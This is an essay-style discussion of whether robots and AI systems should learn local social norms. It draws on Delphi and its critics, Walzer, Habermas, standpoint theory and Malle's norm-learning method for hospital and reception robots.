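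### What counting heads can settle

People often don't know which of their own habits are local. A British visitor may not learn that Dutch friends of different genders commonly greet each other with three kisses on the cheek until he offers someone a handshake. The company's advisers could make a similar mistake. If they all belong to P, they will probably write the rule with sunglasses in mind and not think about niqabs until somebody complains. Consulting more people from Q would do a lot to correct this cultural bias.

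More consultation helps much less if Q has already answered and been outvoted. In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville observed that democratic elections can serve the majority's interests and silence everyone else, which philosophers call the tyranny of the majority. Simple majority voting is arguably neutral as a procedure, because it gives each person one vote and requires the same share of votes for the rule as for its opposite. But if P and Q also disagree about prayer breaks and the canteen menu, the same 300 people will lose every vote, and the robot will learn P's preference each time.

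A higher agreement threshold protects a minority from a narrow majority but not from an overwhelming one. White Americans generally endorsed racial segregation for much of the country's history, and many men and women once thought women unfit to vote. A norm learner that required 75% agreement might well have learned both norms. John Stuart Mill called beliefs that people accept because nobody questions them "dead dogma", and such beliefs are likely to have broad agreement.

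Weighting the groups equally would give Q more say, but then each person in Q would count for more than twice as much as each person in P. Somebody also has to decide which groups to recognize. The smokers, or the six employees who work at night, might also want equal weight. P could reasonably complain that equal weighting isn't neutral either.

The company can't avoid the problem by making the robot treat every visitor alike, either. If the robot asks everyone to uncover their face, a man in sunglasses loses nothing by taking them off, but a woman in a niqab has to go against her religion or go home. If the robot makes no request, the employees who like to see who is coming in are slightly worse off. No design is neutral in effect, though the burden on the woman is plainly heavier than that on the employees.

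### Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgements

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built Delphi, a prominent attempt to learn moral judgements from the public on a large scale, and described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). A user types in a situation, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend", and Delphi returns a short verdict, in this case "it's rude". If the user adds that the two friends have just had a fight, the verdict changes to "it's ok". The public demonstration received more than four million queries.

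Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements that Jiang and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit, especially a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, and others came from the advice column *Dear Abby*. Paid crowdworkers supplied the judgements. The researchers trained Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to predict those judgements. Its predictions matched people's judgements on 92.8% of examples it hadn't seen. OpenAI's GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 60.2% without any examples and 82.8% with thirty.

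The score of 92.8% depends partly on how the researchers counted. Crowdworkers could judge an action good, bad or a matter for the individual. Delphi's free-form answers were correct 80.4% of the time when all three categories were kept separate. Jiang and colleagues thought the boundary between "good" and "a matter for the individual" was often unclear, and when they merged the two, the figure rose to 93.5%. A robot at a reception desk would need to distinguish them, since it should not press visitors about something that people regard as their own business.

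Jiang and colleagues say that their aim is strictly descriptive and that they don't endorse particular answers in the Norm Bank. They give two reasons for learning from examples instead of starting with principles. The first is that present-day machines are bad at applying abstract principles to complicated situations. The second is that humanity has not agreed on moral principles, so scientists who chose some would impose their own values, which Jiang and colleagues call "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone".

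Jiang and colleagues found a model for this approach in the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed that a philosopher could collect many people's judgements about particular cases, look for patterns and state them as general principles. By 1971 he thought that ethics had to "work from both ends", changing some principles because they conflict with common sense and rejecting some common beliefs because they conflict with justice. Jiang and colleagues also think machine morality will need principles from above as well as examples from below.

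The researchers also tested whether Delphi treats people equally. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to make about 8,000 statements, such as "women have the right to equal pay". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of them. The error rate was 6.07% for identities related to social and economic status, such as "poor" or "homeless", and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.19%.

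They then collected new judgements on 78,131 questions that people had typed into the demonstration, many of them about gender, race and other identities, and retrained the model. Its error rate on the original wording fell from 1.3% to 0.68%. This is encouraging, but the test is easy because nearly everyone agrees with a plain statement of equal rights. Even the staff who wanted women to serve the coffee would probably agree that women have the right to equal pay.

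The test also conflicts with the project's descriptive aim. If crowdworkers hold prejudices against homeless people, then a purely descriptive model that shares those prejudices is accurate. Jiang and colleagues count its answer as an error because they assume that everyone should have every right in the Declaration. They also included a dataset about offensive stereotypes in the Norm Bank to reduce racism and sexism. These were good decisions, but in making them the researchers chose some moral principles themselves.

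### The charge of a category error

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) questioned how varied Delphi's sources were, noting that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population, and that the crowdworkers whose backgrounds were recorded in the datasets were mostly white and in the United States. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi mainly reflects the expectations of twenty-first-century America. Delphi correctly treats a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but wrongly approves of it in Qatar.

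A more varied group of crowdworkers would not meet the main objection, which Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, set out in full. Let s be a description of a situation and j a person's judgement of it. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, usually by minimising

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

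over all N recorded pairs. Even if this works perfectly, the model gives the judgements that the people in the data would have given at the time. A sociologist could use such a model to describe those people's views. But Delphi replies "it's wrong", and to call an action wrong is to say how people ought to behave. Talat and colleagues conclude that any model that produces moral judgements is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend.

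Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality as something that averaging can find. They contrast it with a well-known contest in which many people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. Anyone could check that answer with scales, but nobody can check a moral judgement this way, and societies work out their ethics through argument and dissent. In parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma people, and a model that averaged local opinion could learn to rate discrimination against them as acceptable. They call the method "populism without democracy" because it appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to take part in a debate.

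Jiang and colleagues could answer that Delphi predicts what people would say, which is a matter of fact. They also argue that their method is useful whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, refining common sense may lead towards them, and if there aren't, the method still describes what many people believe.

The answer is good for prediction, but averaging people's judgments is unlikely to find moral truth, even if moral truths exist. The average guess of the ox's weight was accurate because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. If everyone had guessed 50 kilograms too high, the average would have been 50 kilograms too high, however many people took part. A prejudice that most people share is this kind of error. Jiang and colleagues warn about crowdworkers' shared prejudices, which are one of their reasons for following Rawls's later advice.

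Whether Delphi commits a category error therefore depends on how people use it. "It's rude" sounds like a verdict, while "Most American crowdworkers would call this rude" is a prediction that a sociologist could check. Once another program relies on it, the same output guides action and is no longer description, although this may be a sensible use of Delphi. Jiang and colleagues built such programs. In one experiment, a language model wrote five possible next sentences for a story, and Delphi's scores determined which one was added. Readers rated the resulting stories as kinder and fairer than those from the other methods tested.

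Talat and colleagues also worry about who is responsible for the model's verdicts. A crowdworker who says something is wrong can defend her opinion or change it. After training, the model combines her answer with thousands of others to judge a situation she never saw, and the result may be a view that no single person holds. A visitor who complained about the receptionist robot could likewise find no one to take responsibility, because the manufacturer would say the rule came from the staff, and the staff would say they had only filled in a questionnaire.

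### Who gave the designers a mandate?

Defenders of norm learning have a strong reply, which is that if following a community's norms is political, so is correcting them, and nobody elected the engineers to do it. An engineer who decides that 660 employees are wrong about face coverings is overruling them based on her own opinion. The next engineer may disagree with her, and the employees can't vote either of them out. On this view, learning from the community is the more modest choice, because it leaves moral authority with the people who have to live with the robot.

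Green, one of the critics, warns against letting unelected and unaccountable technical experts make important decisions about how a society runs. Jiang and colleagues raise the same concern to defend Delphi, and critics can't dismiss it as an excuse because some of them share it. Jiang and colleagues add that society as a whole should decide whether machines follow universal standards or local beliefs.

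The reply shows that designers have no mandate to correct norms, but not that they have one to automate them. The employees said what they expect of visitors, but nobody asked them whether a machine should enforce those expectations at the door, or told them that their answers would have this effect. Some of the 660 might think that a colleague can mention a scarf tactfully but that a robot shouldn't mention it. The visitors, who have to obey, had no say. The questionnaire therefore gives the company some evidence of employees' opinions but little authority to enforce them.

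Malle and colleagues' simulated ward does better, since the people correcting the robot would know what they were teaching it. Even so, the robot gets authority only from the people who take part, which is one reason some researchers favour participatory design. Some of the authority also seems to belong to the company using the robot, not just to the community or the engineers. A company already decides how its human receptionists greet visitors, subject to laws against discrimination, and its managers can answer for the robot in the same way. The engineers' job is then to tell the managers what choices the managers are making.

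Correcting a norm also differs from declining to automate it. If the robot says nothing about faces, the employees can still ask visitors to remove their scarves, and the company has imposed no new rule on anyone. The engineer needs a much weaker mandate for this than for having the robot lecture P about religious freedom. But a machine can't always avoid acting on a norm. A self-driving car must either stop for a pedestrian or drive on, and a hospital robot that needs to know what a patient wants for lunch must ask somebody.

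### An argument against hiding the choice

The mandate reply and the neutrality argument support much the same conclusion. Whether a company follows norms, corrects them, or keeps its robot silent, it isn't neutral, so lack of neutrality can't be a reason to prefer one of these options over another. It does count against a company that says it made no choice, and against engineers who believe they made none.

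Hiding the choice also does harm, because people can't object to a decision they don't know anyone made. Green thinks political judgements in data science escape scrutiny when they look like technical ones. Employees in Q who hear that the robot "learned our norms" may conclude there is nothing to discuss. They would have more to say if the company posted a notice that it had asked the staff in March, required 60% support, and found 66% support for the rule overall but only 10% in Q. The notice could also name the manager who chose the threshold.

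People who want to improve society can also hide their choices. Green criticises projects that use data for "social good" without saying what is good. Some projects with this label try to make the police more accountable, while others help the police to classify gang crimes. A designer who removed the rule about face coverings and called the result "ethical AI" would be doing something similar. She too should say which norm she rejected, whom she consulted and what she thinks is wrong with it.

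A notice would probably not satisfy Green, who wants data scientists to answer for the effects of their work as well as disclose their assumptions. The woman in the niqab would still have to uncover her face or leave. But an objection to how the robot treats her is no longer about neutrality. A critic who argues that the company should never have taught the robot this rule, however openly, has to show that the rule is unjust, and two thirds of the staff think it isn't.

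## By what standard a critic can call a shared norm unjust

Employees who defend the rule about uncovered faces can use the critic's own theory against her. Critics stress that people take their moral views, and much of their sense of what to notice, from the society around them. If that explains why 660 employees support the rule, it presumably also explains why the critic opposes it. She learned her view from teachers and friends, as they learned theirs, so they can ask why hers should count for more.

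Mitra asks readers to imagine two articles relevant to a search about the American civil rights movement, one anti-racist and one white supremacist, and writes that "surely these two articles do not deserve equal exposure". Most readers will agree, but the word "surely" won't persuade those who don't. Haslanger takes up the questions that the philosopher Robin Celikates calls the normative challenge: whether there are objective moral truths by which to judge a society, how anyone could know them, and what else criticism could rest on if there are none.

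A view that someone learned from her society can still be true, just as arithmetic learned at school is true. But the critic can't dismiss the employees' view because of where it came from and then make an exception for her own. She needs a reason that both sides can examine. Haslanger rightly points out that people can know slavery is wrong without a theory of justice, but few cases on a hospital ward or at a reception desk are as clear.

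Critical theorists also face a dilemma about where to find their standard. If they bring it from outside the society, they risk paternalism or even despotism, as the philosopher Axel Honneth warned. If they use only values that people already hold, they may be unable to see past the ideology they want to criticise.

### Holding people to what they profess

*Immanent critique* judges a society by its own professed values. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1985) defended a version of it against the charge that it ties the critic to the status quo. He compared a society's morality to a house that one family has lived in for generations, full of unplanned additions. The critic makes sense of that morality as a judge makes sense of conflicting laws and precedents, without needing to discover or invent a new moral law.

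Walzer argued that existing values can support criticism because rulers have to justify themselves. He took this point from Marx and from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. Even a class that rules for its own benefit has to claim to serve everyone, and to be believed, it has to include some of what its subjects want in its stated values. When the French revolutionaries spoke of equality, for example, they mostly meant equality before the law and careers open to talent. But the word could mean more than that, and radicals later used it to condemn capitalism.

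John Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) likewise started from a belief that English Protestants already held, that only sincere faith could save a person. Locke argued that persecution could at most force people into an outward show of faith, so it couldn't save anyone. His readers could accept this without giving up their theology.

Immanent critique works well on a firm whose handbook says men and women are equal but whose staff ignore female managers. The critic could time how long employees take to act on instructions from male and female managers of the same rank, and compare the results with the handbook. Employees who sincerely believe in equality would then have a reason of their own to change.

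They might reply that the handbook only promises equal pay and a fair chance of promotion. Walzer accepted that no interpretation is final, but he thought some are better than others because they fit more closely with a community's other values. If the firm also expects everyone to follow a manager's instructions, the narrow reading fits badly. In his view, a survey couldn't find the best interpretation, just as the best reading of a poem isn't the sum of all its readers' responses. If he is right, a machine that averaged the employees' definitions of equality wouldn't settle the argument.

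The firm could also end the contradiction by deleting the sentence about equality. Its managers would no longer be hypocrites, but the women would be no better off.

A society that professes hierarchy is therefore a much harder case for a critic who relies on the society's own values. Suppose that everyone is born into a trade and that lords justify their rank by saying they protect the people below them. A critic can condemn a lord who lets his tenants starve, but even if he reforms, the hierarchy remains. Walzer remarked that where children inherit their parents' work, people might not understand the idea of a career open to talents. He saw no reason to think such people morally benighted. If they didn't understand the idea, a weaver's daughter who would have made a fine physician would have no complaint that her neighbours could recognise.

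One of Walzer's two replies was that nearly every society prohibits murder, deception, betrayal and gross cruelty. He cited the sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who argued that Spain had no right to enforce natural law on people in Central America who didn't acknowledge it, but could defend victims of human sacrifice. Walzer added that Spanish criticism of sacrifice mostly served to justify conquest. In any case, this minimal code doesn't protect the weaver's daughter from a lifetime of weaving.

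His other reply was that almost every society, however closed, has something critics can appeal to. Even in a small, strict religious community, a critic can appeal to the wider religion or to the country's political ideals. This may not help the weaver's daughter, but it helps with robots, because a ward belongs to a hospital, a profession and a country, and at least one of them probably professes respect for patients.

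### Asking whether everyone could accept the norm

Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School, proposed a standard that doesn't depend on the values a society professes. According to his *discourse principle*, a norm is valid only if everyone it may affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. In such a discussion, anyone may take part, raise a need or question a claim, and nobody may use threats or rank to win. A society that forbids a weaver's daughter to speak doesn't meet these conditions.

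Support of 66%, or even 90%, would not be enough for the rule about uncovered faces, because the rule must be acceptable to everyone affected, including visitors, whom the company's questionnaire left out. A discussion might also produce a rule that nobody had put to the vote, such as letting a woman in a niqab show her face to a female employee in private.

Walzer, drawing on the philosopher Raymond Geuss, objected that the conditions for such a discussion are either too strict or too loose. If Habermas specifies them in detail, they limit what anyone can say, and a philosopher could write the whole conversation alone. If he specifies them only roughly, the discussion resembles ordinary democratic debate, which can end in a bad decision. An engineer who had a language model simulate a free discussion among employees and visitors would face the first problem in an extreme form, since no employee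 or visitor would have said anything.

Growing up with a norm may also lead people to accept it freely even though it harms them. Haslanger uses the French Marxist Louis Althusser's term "good subjects" for people who treat their society's norms as binding, so that nobody has to force them to comply. The daughters on the ward might all agree, without any pressure, that a good daughter stays to help at mealtimes.

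Even people's idea of what they need can depend on custom. Adam Smith observed that a respectable labourer in his day would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. In Scotland, custom made leather shoes a necessity for the poorest men, while women of the same rank could go barefoot without discredit. Haslanger asks why only the men needed shoes. Eighteenth-century Scots discussing the question freely might have concluded that the women were fine without them. Habermas could answer that people with such ideas weren't yet discussing freely, but somebody would then have to judge when a discussion was free, and by what standard.

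Walzer had another objection to moral principles that philosophers design. He imagined travellers from different cultures who meet in outer space and work out rules for getting along. The rules may work very well there, but he saw no reason for the travellers to live by them at home, just as people have no reason to model their homes on a hotel room. This is a good objection to redesigning family life around such rules. It matters less at a reception desk or on a hospital ward, where people from different backgrounds have to get along for a short time, as they do in a hotel.

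### Starting with the people who bear the costs

*Standpoint theory* holds that people whom a norm harms are better placed to see the harm. A patient in a wheelchair notices each time a nurse talks past her, while the nurse may never notice. The critic can therefore answer the employees who asked why her view should outrank theirs. She can admit that society shaped her as much as it shaped them and still have evidence they lack.

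Haslanger warns that being burdened by a practice doesn't by itself give people a critical standpoint on it. They may learn what the practice is like without seeing what is wrong with it, and members of the same group often disagree. People have to achieve a critical standpoint, and one way is *consciousness raising*, in which they compare experiences and come to see their situation differently.

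In 1974, for example, the Black women who became the Combahee River Collective began meeting. They found that all of them had been considered ugly because they were smart, and they coined the term "smart-ugly" for it. Each had reason to see her experience as personal until she heard the others describe theirs.

A more recent case comes from Bethesda-Chevy Chase High School in the United States, where girls learned in 2019 that boys had ranked them by looks on a list, with scores from 5.5 to 9.4, worked out to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention. Forty girls then went to the main office to protest, and the school held a two-and-a-half-hour meeting at which several of them described harassment and abuse. The boy responsible for the list said afterwards that it hadn't seemed so terrible in a culture where such talk was normal, and he was probably right about the norm among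 his friends.

Haslanger distinguishes a complaint from mere displeasure, such as a child's dislike of bedtime. People with a complaint should check whether others in the same social position have had similar experiences, or whether they have just met one unpleasant person or behaved badly themselves. They may need to do this away from the dominant group, because there is evidence that power makes people less compassionate. If the complaint passes these checks, they have a real claim on others, though other claims may outweigh it.

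The main difficulty is that recognizing a burden doesn't show that it is unjust. A smoker who has to stand outside in the rain knows the burden of a smoking ban better than anyone, but the ban may still be fair. Employees who dislike covered faces could hold meetings, compare experiences and come away convinced that they were the victims. Haslanger accepts that a powerful change of outlook may be mistaken. She mentions that someone described a meeting between Henry Kissinger and television executives as "consciousness-raising".

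The employees' complaint would probably look weak under Haslanger's tests, since they lose little when a visitor covers her face. But comparing their loss with the woman's requires a moral judgement that neither side's experience can supply alone. Haslanger gets some help from the political theorist Danielle Allen, who points out that even in just democracies, some citizens have to give things up for others. A pattern in which the same group repeatedly makes the sacrifice while another benefits is a sign of injustice.

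The three approaches can work together. In *Culture and Critique*, Haslanger argues that social movements are an effective way to change a culture. A movement can gather complaints from people whom a norm harms, appeal to values that others already profess, and demand a discussion in which everyone affected can speak. This gives most people reasons that don't depend on who taught the critic, though it doesn't prove to a determined defender of hierarchy that people are equals.

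### What a critic may miss in an old norm

Traditionalists ask in return why a critic's reasoning should outrank a norm that has worked for generations. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who attacked the French Revolution, thought one person's reason was small beside the experience stored in a nation's customs. The economist Friedrich Hayek later explained that customs could store this experience because groups try out different rules and keep those that work, without anyone having to understand why.

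Suppose the night nurses always leave the bathroom light on and the door ajar, though none of them can say why. A critic who dislikes waste has the robot switch the light off, and within a month two patients fall on their way to the toilet. The habit of asking companions may also reflect knowledge, since companions might remember allergies that exhausted patients forget. A robot that never spoke to companions would then be dangerous.

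This is a good argument for changing norms carefully, and for trying a change on one ward before the whole hospital. It is a weaker defence of a norm that burdens people who had no power to change it. Nurses would have stopped questioning companions long ago if it had been inconvenient for them, but the inconvenience to patients did not make them stop. The norm's survival is therefore good evidence that it suits nurses, but not that it suits patients.

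Walzer made a related criticism of Michael Oakeshott, a conservative philosopher who wanted people to develop the suggestions already present in their everyday conduct, without appealing to general concepts such as liberty or equality. Walzer replied that a people's ideals, stories and ceremonies are as much a part of its culture as its daily habits. A robot that learns only from behaviour misses those ideals, stories and ceremonies, so even a traditionalist has reason to find its record of the culture incomplete.

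### Appropriateness without agreement on moral truth

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) avoid looking for a moral standard that everyone shares. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent, and a norm as behaviour that people encourage through a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval that holds across a large group of strangers. What is appropriate depends on the setting. An assistant for writing comedy may swear, but one for a kindergarten teacher should not.

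Leibo and colleagues think that societies contain deep disagreements that no argument will resolve, and that norms, courts and legislatures let people live together anyway. They reject a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a superintelligent machine should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. They think people might not agree even then. For the same reason, Habermas's discussion might not end in agreement either.

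They cite a later work by Walzer for the claim that different cultures' moralities don't rest on a shared human core. Walzer was less sceptical in his 1985 lectures, where he described the nearly universal prohibitions as a framework for any moral life but denied that anyone could deduce a whole morality from them.

On this theory, a stable but oppressive convention can be entirely appropriate. Leibo and colleagues accept this, writing that people once considered the conduct involved in slavery appropriate, although it now seems abhorrent, and that "appropriate" doesn't correspond exactly to "morally good". They also cite research by Babcock and colleagues showing that women are asked to do necessary but unrewarding tasks, and agree to do them, more often than men. The paper's own examples of appropriate behaviour that helps others include some of these tasks, such as doing a share of the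 administrative work. By the theory's standard, then, a robot that asked a woman to serve the coffee could be behaving appropriately.

Their concession doesn't explain why today's judgement of slavery is better than the earlier one. They do have a standard of a kind, collective flourishing, which they describe in terms of cooperation, adaptation, innovation and growth. It lets them criticise manners that discourage political talk and so keep people from learning how unpopular a dictatorship is. They also want the people who lose from a decision about a shared AI system to stay engaged in society.

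A society could be orderly, inventive and growing while it oppressed a minority who took part because they had nowhere else to go. To condemn it, a critic would have to say that the minority's flourishing counts as much as everyone else's. That is a moral principle, and a society that professes hierarchy would reject it.

Leibo and colleagues also hold that one person can't change what is appropriate among strangers, though deliberate collective action can. By their theory, the first nurse to direct her questions to patients in wheelchairs would be acting inappropriately until enough colleagues did the same. The 2026 model of personal assistants that Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero worked on can't show when such a reformer is right, because it measures social fit rather than justice.

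### What a norm learner would have to record

The five items that Malle and colleagues store are close to what the theory of appropriateness needs, but the other approaches need more. For the ward's habit of asking companions, the extra entries might look like the ones below, whose details are invented.

| Standard | What the learner should add | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Immanent critique | Values the community professes, and where it professes them | The hospital's charter promises to involve patients in their care |
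| Free discussion | Everyone affected, their objections and the replies | Nobody has asked the patients |
| Standpoint theory | Who bears the costs, in their own words | Patients in wheelchairs feel that staff treat them as children |
| Tradition | The norm's age, the reasons people give, and what happened when it lapsed | Companions have twice mentioned a forgotten allergy |
| Appropriateness | Who approves or disapproves of whom, and in what setting | Nurses scold colleagues who hold up the round |

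The costs need a separate entry because an average can hide them. The community in the original record was the ward's nurses, so the patients' views didn't affect the force D_f. Suppose the hospital asks 50 patients instead. The 45 who don't use wheelchairs mildly favour the habit, at +0.2, and the five who do use them strongly oppose it, at −0.8. The average is (45 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.8)/50, or +0.1, so the robot would go on asking companions.

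The learner should store the two values separately and note which group the action affects. An interval from −0.8 to +0.2 would look like uncertainty that more data could reduce, even though both groups have given a clear answer. Someone would also have to compare entries to find the pattern Allen describes, since the same patients may lose a little under many different norms.

Objections are harder to record than burdens. A record with no objections may mean that nobody minds or that nobody dared to speak, so the learner should also store how many people had a chance to object and who was listening. If someone from outside the ward asked 40 patients in private and none objected, that would be fairly good evidence that they didn't mind, while a year without complaints from patients nobody had asked would be almost no evidence.

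## The case for learning local norms for narrow social tasks

Few hospitals would put off using robots until one could keep such full records. A robot that delivers linen now has to choose where to wait, whom to speak to and how to get through doors. Defenders of norm learning start from this practical need, and some make only modest claims for the method.

### What the defenders say

The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen laid some of the groundwork in their book *Moral Machines*. They aim for what they call functional morality, which doesn't require a machine to be a conscious moral agent. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a machine has functional morality if it regulates its behaviour in light of the harm it may cause or the duties it may neglect. Yale Scientific explains that this becomes necessary when designers can no longer predict the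 outcomes. Designers can then work top-down, by installing a few principles such as the Ten Commandments, or bottom-up, by having the machine learn suitable responses somewhat as a child does, or they can combine the two. The hybrid approach that *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* recommends comes from a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach.

Norm learning is a bottom-up method, so it fits this framework, but the framework doesn't settle whether a machine ought to learn the norms of a particular ward.

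In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz (2015) divide moral competence into five elements: a system of norms, which is the most basic, and a moral vocabulary, moral judgement, moral decision-making and moral communication. They list what ordinary people expect of one another, without claiming to determine what "true" moral competence is, and think people will expect at least some of it from robots too. A robot could have only some of the elements. For example, it could notice that someone has broken a norm without being able to decide what to do about it.

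They thought that AI in 2015 could already manage the norms if designers kept to a small set of contexts, such as home care for elderly people. Malle made the same point in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). A care robot may lack the norms for a kindergarten, but it will never work in one. He said a robot should learn the norms of its community, which is the answer people implicitly give about a newborn child.

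The comparison with a child is less reassuring than it sounds, because the robot stays on the ward with the people who taught it. A child leaves home, meets other families and may come to reject some of what her parents taught her.

Scheutz later told Tufts Now, in *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), that "norm alignment" would be a better name for what researchers usually call "value alignment", the task of making machines behave consistently with human values.

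Rolf, Crook and Steil's *From social interaction to ethical AI* (2018) goes further and bases a robot's ethics on social acceptability. The University of Oxford's abstract for a talk on the same proposal, which has the same title, gives two reasons. First, much of the debate about machine ethics concerns dilemmas on which people disagree, which suggests that researchers are asking the wrong questions. Second, a machine that keeps learning from people after delivery will change, so its makers can't vet it as they would a product that stays the same, such as a kettle. The talk concludes that designers should look strictly at what behaviour seems socially acceptable, and make machines receptive to feedback from the people around them. Rolf and colleagues therefore want robots to have social reward mechanisms, and suggest describing a robot as having "needs" to connect those rewards to goals.

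The observation about vetting is correct, and it is a problem for any robot that updates its norms. But the word "strictly" makes a great deal depend on social acceptance. If nurses and companions are content and the patient in the wheelchair says nothing, every signal the robot receives will indicate that its behaviour is acceptable.

### A fuller argument

These papers mostly explain how to build such robots. They do not answer critical theory point by point, but one can build an answer from them.

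1. A robot in a social role follows some norms, whatever its makers intend.
2. If it doesn't know the local norms, it will inconvenience or harm people.
3. Most norms of a narrow task are coordination rules, which work because everybody does the same thing.
4. In a narrow task, people can notice and correct the robot's mistakes.
5. Therefore a robot with a narrow task should learn the local norms, because working without them, or with norms from somewhere else, would be worse.

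The first premise is hard to deny. A robot with no rule about queues still ends up at the back, at the front, or across the middle of one. The people it pushes past will judge this by a social norm, even if its makers never thought of it that way.

The second claim is also plausible. Suppose the staff on one ward always keep the left side of the corridor clear for beds on their way to surgery, but nobody has put up a sign. A robot that learned its norms in another hospital parks its trolley on the left, and a patient has to wait while somebody moves it.

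The third premise matters more to the argument. The roboticist Kuipers gives the example of a road on which people may drive anywhere. Everyone has to go slowly in case somebody comes the other way. Once everyone agrees to drive on the right, they travel faster and more safely. Driving on the left would have worked equally well, and before keeping right, a driver from abroad has no reason to ask whether the rule is just.

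One can test whether a ward's rule only coordinates people by imagining that everyone switched to the opposite rule together. If the staff kept the right side of the corridor clear instead of the left, nobody would be worse off after the first week. If they all began to put their questions to the patient in the wheelchair instead of the person accompanying her, she would gain and the nurses might lose a little time. The rule about questions also coordinates people, since a conversation goes badly when two people answer or neither does, but the patient and the nurses have different interests in which rule is followed.

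Invented scores make the difference visible. The patient's score comes first in each pair and the nurse's second.

| | Patient answers | Patient leaves it to her companion |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse asks the patient | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Nurse asks the companion | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the ward has settled in the bottom right corner. If the patient speaks up on her own, her score drops from 1 to 0, because the nurse is looking at somebody else. If the nurse turns to her without warning, the nurse's score drops from 2 to 0. Neither gains by changing alone, so the practice is stable, and a learner that watched it would see smooth conversations. Yet the patient would be much better off in the top left corner, where the combined score is also higher.

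Kuipers describes morality and ethics as principles for "avoiding poor local optima", meaning arrangements that look best only when compared with small changes, such as the bottom right corner. A machine that learns what people now do will help keep them there. Whether most norms of a narrow task are more like the corridor or the conversation is an empirical question. Malle and colleagues sorted the norms they collected by context, not by this distinction.

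As for correction, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* observes that a robot in a social setting will have teachers all around it. It admits that not all of them will be good, and that some will even try to corrupt the robot, as people did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. It answers that communities have to make up for the failings of some of their members, as they do when they bring up children. That may be enough when one porter teaches the robot to barge through doors, but if most of the staff do the same, their corrections will teach the robot to barge through doors too.

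### Keeping the task small

The last two premises are much more plausible for a robot that carries linen than for one that runs a hospital, so the defence depends on keeping the task narrow. In *bounded norm learning*, designers set four limits beforehand, and people can correct the robot afterwards.

| Limit | For the linen robot | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Staff and patients of one ward | It learns to walk in without knocking from surgeons down the corridor |
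| Role | Carrying things and taking simple messages | It learns what a nurse may do, and does it |
| Contexts | Corridor, bedside, linen room, front desk | It interrupts a family's last visit to ask about towels |
| Actions | Wait, move, announce itself, ask, hand over | It begins to give patients advice |

Explore AI Ethics (2017), which outlines guidelines for autonomous systems, warns that not all of a community's norms apply equally to humans and machines, a limit that is easy to overlook. A nurse may sit on a frightened patient's bed and take his hand, but he may not want a robot to do either. So a robot can learn only part of its job by watching nurses. What people expect of a robot is harder to observe, at least until one has been on the ward for a while.

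### From a list of norms to a robot on the ward

Malle and colleagues describe a method in four stages that would produce such a robot.

The designers begin by identifying norms. They specify the community and the robot's role, choose the relevant contexts, and ask community members which norms apply in each. For a nursing robot, they would also read training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people concerned. They expect the resulting *starting norm base* to be incomplete.

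Next, the designers put the norms into a program that has no body yet. The starting norm base is like a grid, with contexts along one side and actions along the other. Each filled cell gives the force of the norm for that action in that context. Most cells stay empty, and the robot treats those actions as irrelevant in those contexts. With 12 contexts, 40 actions and seven norms per context, for instance, the designers would fill 84 of the 480 cells.

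The robot first has to recognise its context. It then retrieves the norms for that context and looks for a plan that completes its task with the smallest total penalty for broken norms. Suppose it has to deliver Ms Jones's medication while she is dozing. The norms for the room might be to announce oneself when bringing medication (+0.7), to be quiet (+0.6) and to be efficient (+0.3). Entering silently carries a penalty of 0.7, and calling out from the door carries a penalty of 0.6. Waiting at the bedside until she stirs and then speaking softly takes longer, but the penalty is only 0.3, so the robot waits.

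Malle and colleagues give the robot penalties but no rewards for obeying norms. Otherwise it could collect endless credit for all the things it isn't doing, such as crashing into the furniture. They also suggest a threshold of force, such as 0.5, below which it would have to consult a supervisor before trading one norm against another. (One might have expected the strong norms to need the supervisor.)

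An ordinary planning program looks for the most efficient way to reach its goal and treats good manners as a restriction. Malle and colleagues instead make efficiency one norm among others, and have people in the community decide how much it matters compared with being polite or stopping to answer a question. This is attractive because a ward can tell its robot to slow down. But it also gives the number assigned to efficiency great influence over what the robot does. If the demand to ask patients directly has a force of +0.5 and efficiency has +0.3, the robot asks the patient. If a short-staffed ward raises efficiency to +0.6 and asking the companion is quicker, the robot will ask the companion, although nobody has changed the norm about patients.

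The third stage is the *norm-learning game*. A person from the ward describes a situation to the program, for example that it is at the front desk and the supervising nurse has asked it to take Ms Jones her medication. The program proposes an action, and the person corrects it. The program can make three kinds of mistake. It may misjudge the context, perhaps because it hasn't detected that a doctor is in the room. It may lack a norm, such as the need for the chief physician's permission before collecting pain medication. Or it may have the right norms but give them the wrong weight, and go through an open door before announcing itself. The person can correct each kind of mistake separately.

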